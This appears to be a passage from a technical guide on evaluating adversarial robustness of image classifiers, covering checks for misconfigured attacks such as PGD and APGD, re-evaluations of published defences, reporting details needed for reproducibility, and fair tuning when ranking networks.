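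### Checks for a badly configured attack

A weak attack and a robust network both produce high robust accuracy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six automatic checks to tell them apart.

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the faulty part of the network |
| Stability | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes |
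| Lost successes | An earlier point fools the network but the final one does not | Return the best point |
| Convergence | The best loss is still improving near the end | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Target | The example fools a stand-in network but not the real one | Include every part of the real network in the attack |
| Unlimited budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image freely | Change the loss |

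The convergence check measures the share of the total improvement in the best loss that came in the last ten iterations. If the best loss improved by 8 over the whole run and by 0.1 in those ten iterations, the share is 1.25%. This exceeds the 1% threshold, so the tester should run the attack for longer.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking gradients and stability on a few images before the full attack, because the later steps are pointless if either check fails. The next three checks come after the run. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, the tester tries the attack with no limit on the perturbation size.

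Simple settings caused large errors in several published evaluations. The designers of one ensemble of networks tested it with ten steps of PGD. In the re-evaluation, ten steps left the ensemble 48% accurate, and 100 steps reduced this to 0%. For a defence that detects adversarial examples, PGD with 50 steps and unnormalised gradients left 77% accuracy. Normalising the gradients and taking 100 steps reduced this to 1%.

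APGD doesn't remove the need for such checks. On the same detector, it left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy but 68% with DLR. On another defence that rejects suspicious inputs, it left 2% with cross-entropy and 20% with DLR. Pintor and colleagues found that the second defence gave nearly equal scores to all classes on unusual inputs, which made DLR's denominator extremely small.

The unlimited-budget check is harder to interpret. It raised an alarm on all six published defences that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD. On one defence, it flagged all ten sampled images. APGD had left that network 90% accurate, but Scionis and colleagues report 0% accuracy under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same defence. On the other five, the check flagged two to five images out of ten. These alarms don't necessarily mean a large error, because an unlimited attack can reach images far outside the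 budget, where the loss surface may be quite different.

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a problem known to have a solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns the network into a two-class classifier that has at least one adversarial example for every test image, then counts how often the attack finds one. An attack needs a score of 0.95 to pass, and the original attack on one defence scored 0.04. In one case, freezing layers properly during the attack and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps produced a perfect score. Failing this test shows that an attack is weak, but some weak attacks also pass.

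Many papers only check whether more computation changes the result. *MemLoss* (2025), for instance, reports that more iterations or restarts lowered a network's robust accuracy only slightly. This check rules out an attack that stopped too soon but not a bad loss, because an attack whose gradients are all zero gives the same result after 20 steps as after 20,000.

### What a reproducible result needs

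Even a short label such as "PGD-10 with five restarts" can be ambiguous. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), PGD-10×5 means five restarts for each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, plus a one-step attack. That makes ten PGD runs per image, not five. The paper states this explicitly, so another researcher can repeat the test. A full description should cover the following:

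- **Network and data:** the exact weights, the test images, and whether the accuracy counts images that the network already misclassified.
- **Budget:** the norm and size, and whether the limit applies before or after preprocessing. If preprocessing divides brightness by 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the processed values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image.
- **Loss:** the formula, any rescaling of the logits, the target classes, and the iteration at which the loss changes.
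- **Optimizer:** the update rule and its constants, including Adam's η, and how the attack enforces the budget.
- **Steps and runs:** the initial step size and its units, the schedule, the number of iterations, the starting points and the number of restarts.
- **Result:** whether the attack keeps the best point or the last one, and how it combines runs.
- **Software and cost:** the library and version, the random seeds, and the number of forward and backward passes.
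- **Tuning:** the settings that the tester tried, the ranges, and the images used to choose among them.

The last item is easy to leave out, but without it a reader can't tell whether one attack did better because of its design or because it was tuned more thoroughly.

### Tuning for each network

Tuning an attack separately for each network gives a better estimate of that network's robustness, because trying more settings can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The tester can even tune on the test images for this purpose. When comparing attacks, however, tuning on the test images would exaggerate the advantage of whichever attack was tuned over more settings.

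Networks are harder to rank fairly. If one network has 52% accuracy under a standard attack and another has 50% under an attack tuned for a week, the difference may come entirely from the extra tuning. Using the same fixed attack on both doesn't solve the problem, because its settings can suit one network better than the other. For example, logit squeezing ranked above adversarial training under default PGD for this reason.

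For a fairer comparison, the tester searches the same candidate losses, optimizers, schedules and ranges for every network, using the same number of queries. The tester then combines all the runs image by image, including those with settings the search did not select. Publishing the result of a standard attack beside the tuned one keeps the figures comparable with older work. If two networks differ by less than the tuning changed either result, the difference is too uncertain to rank them.
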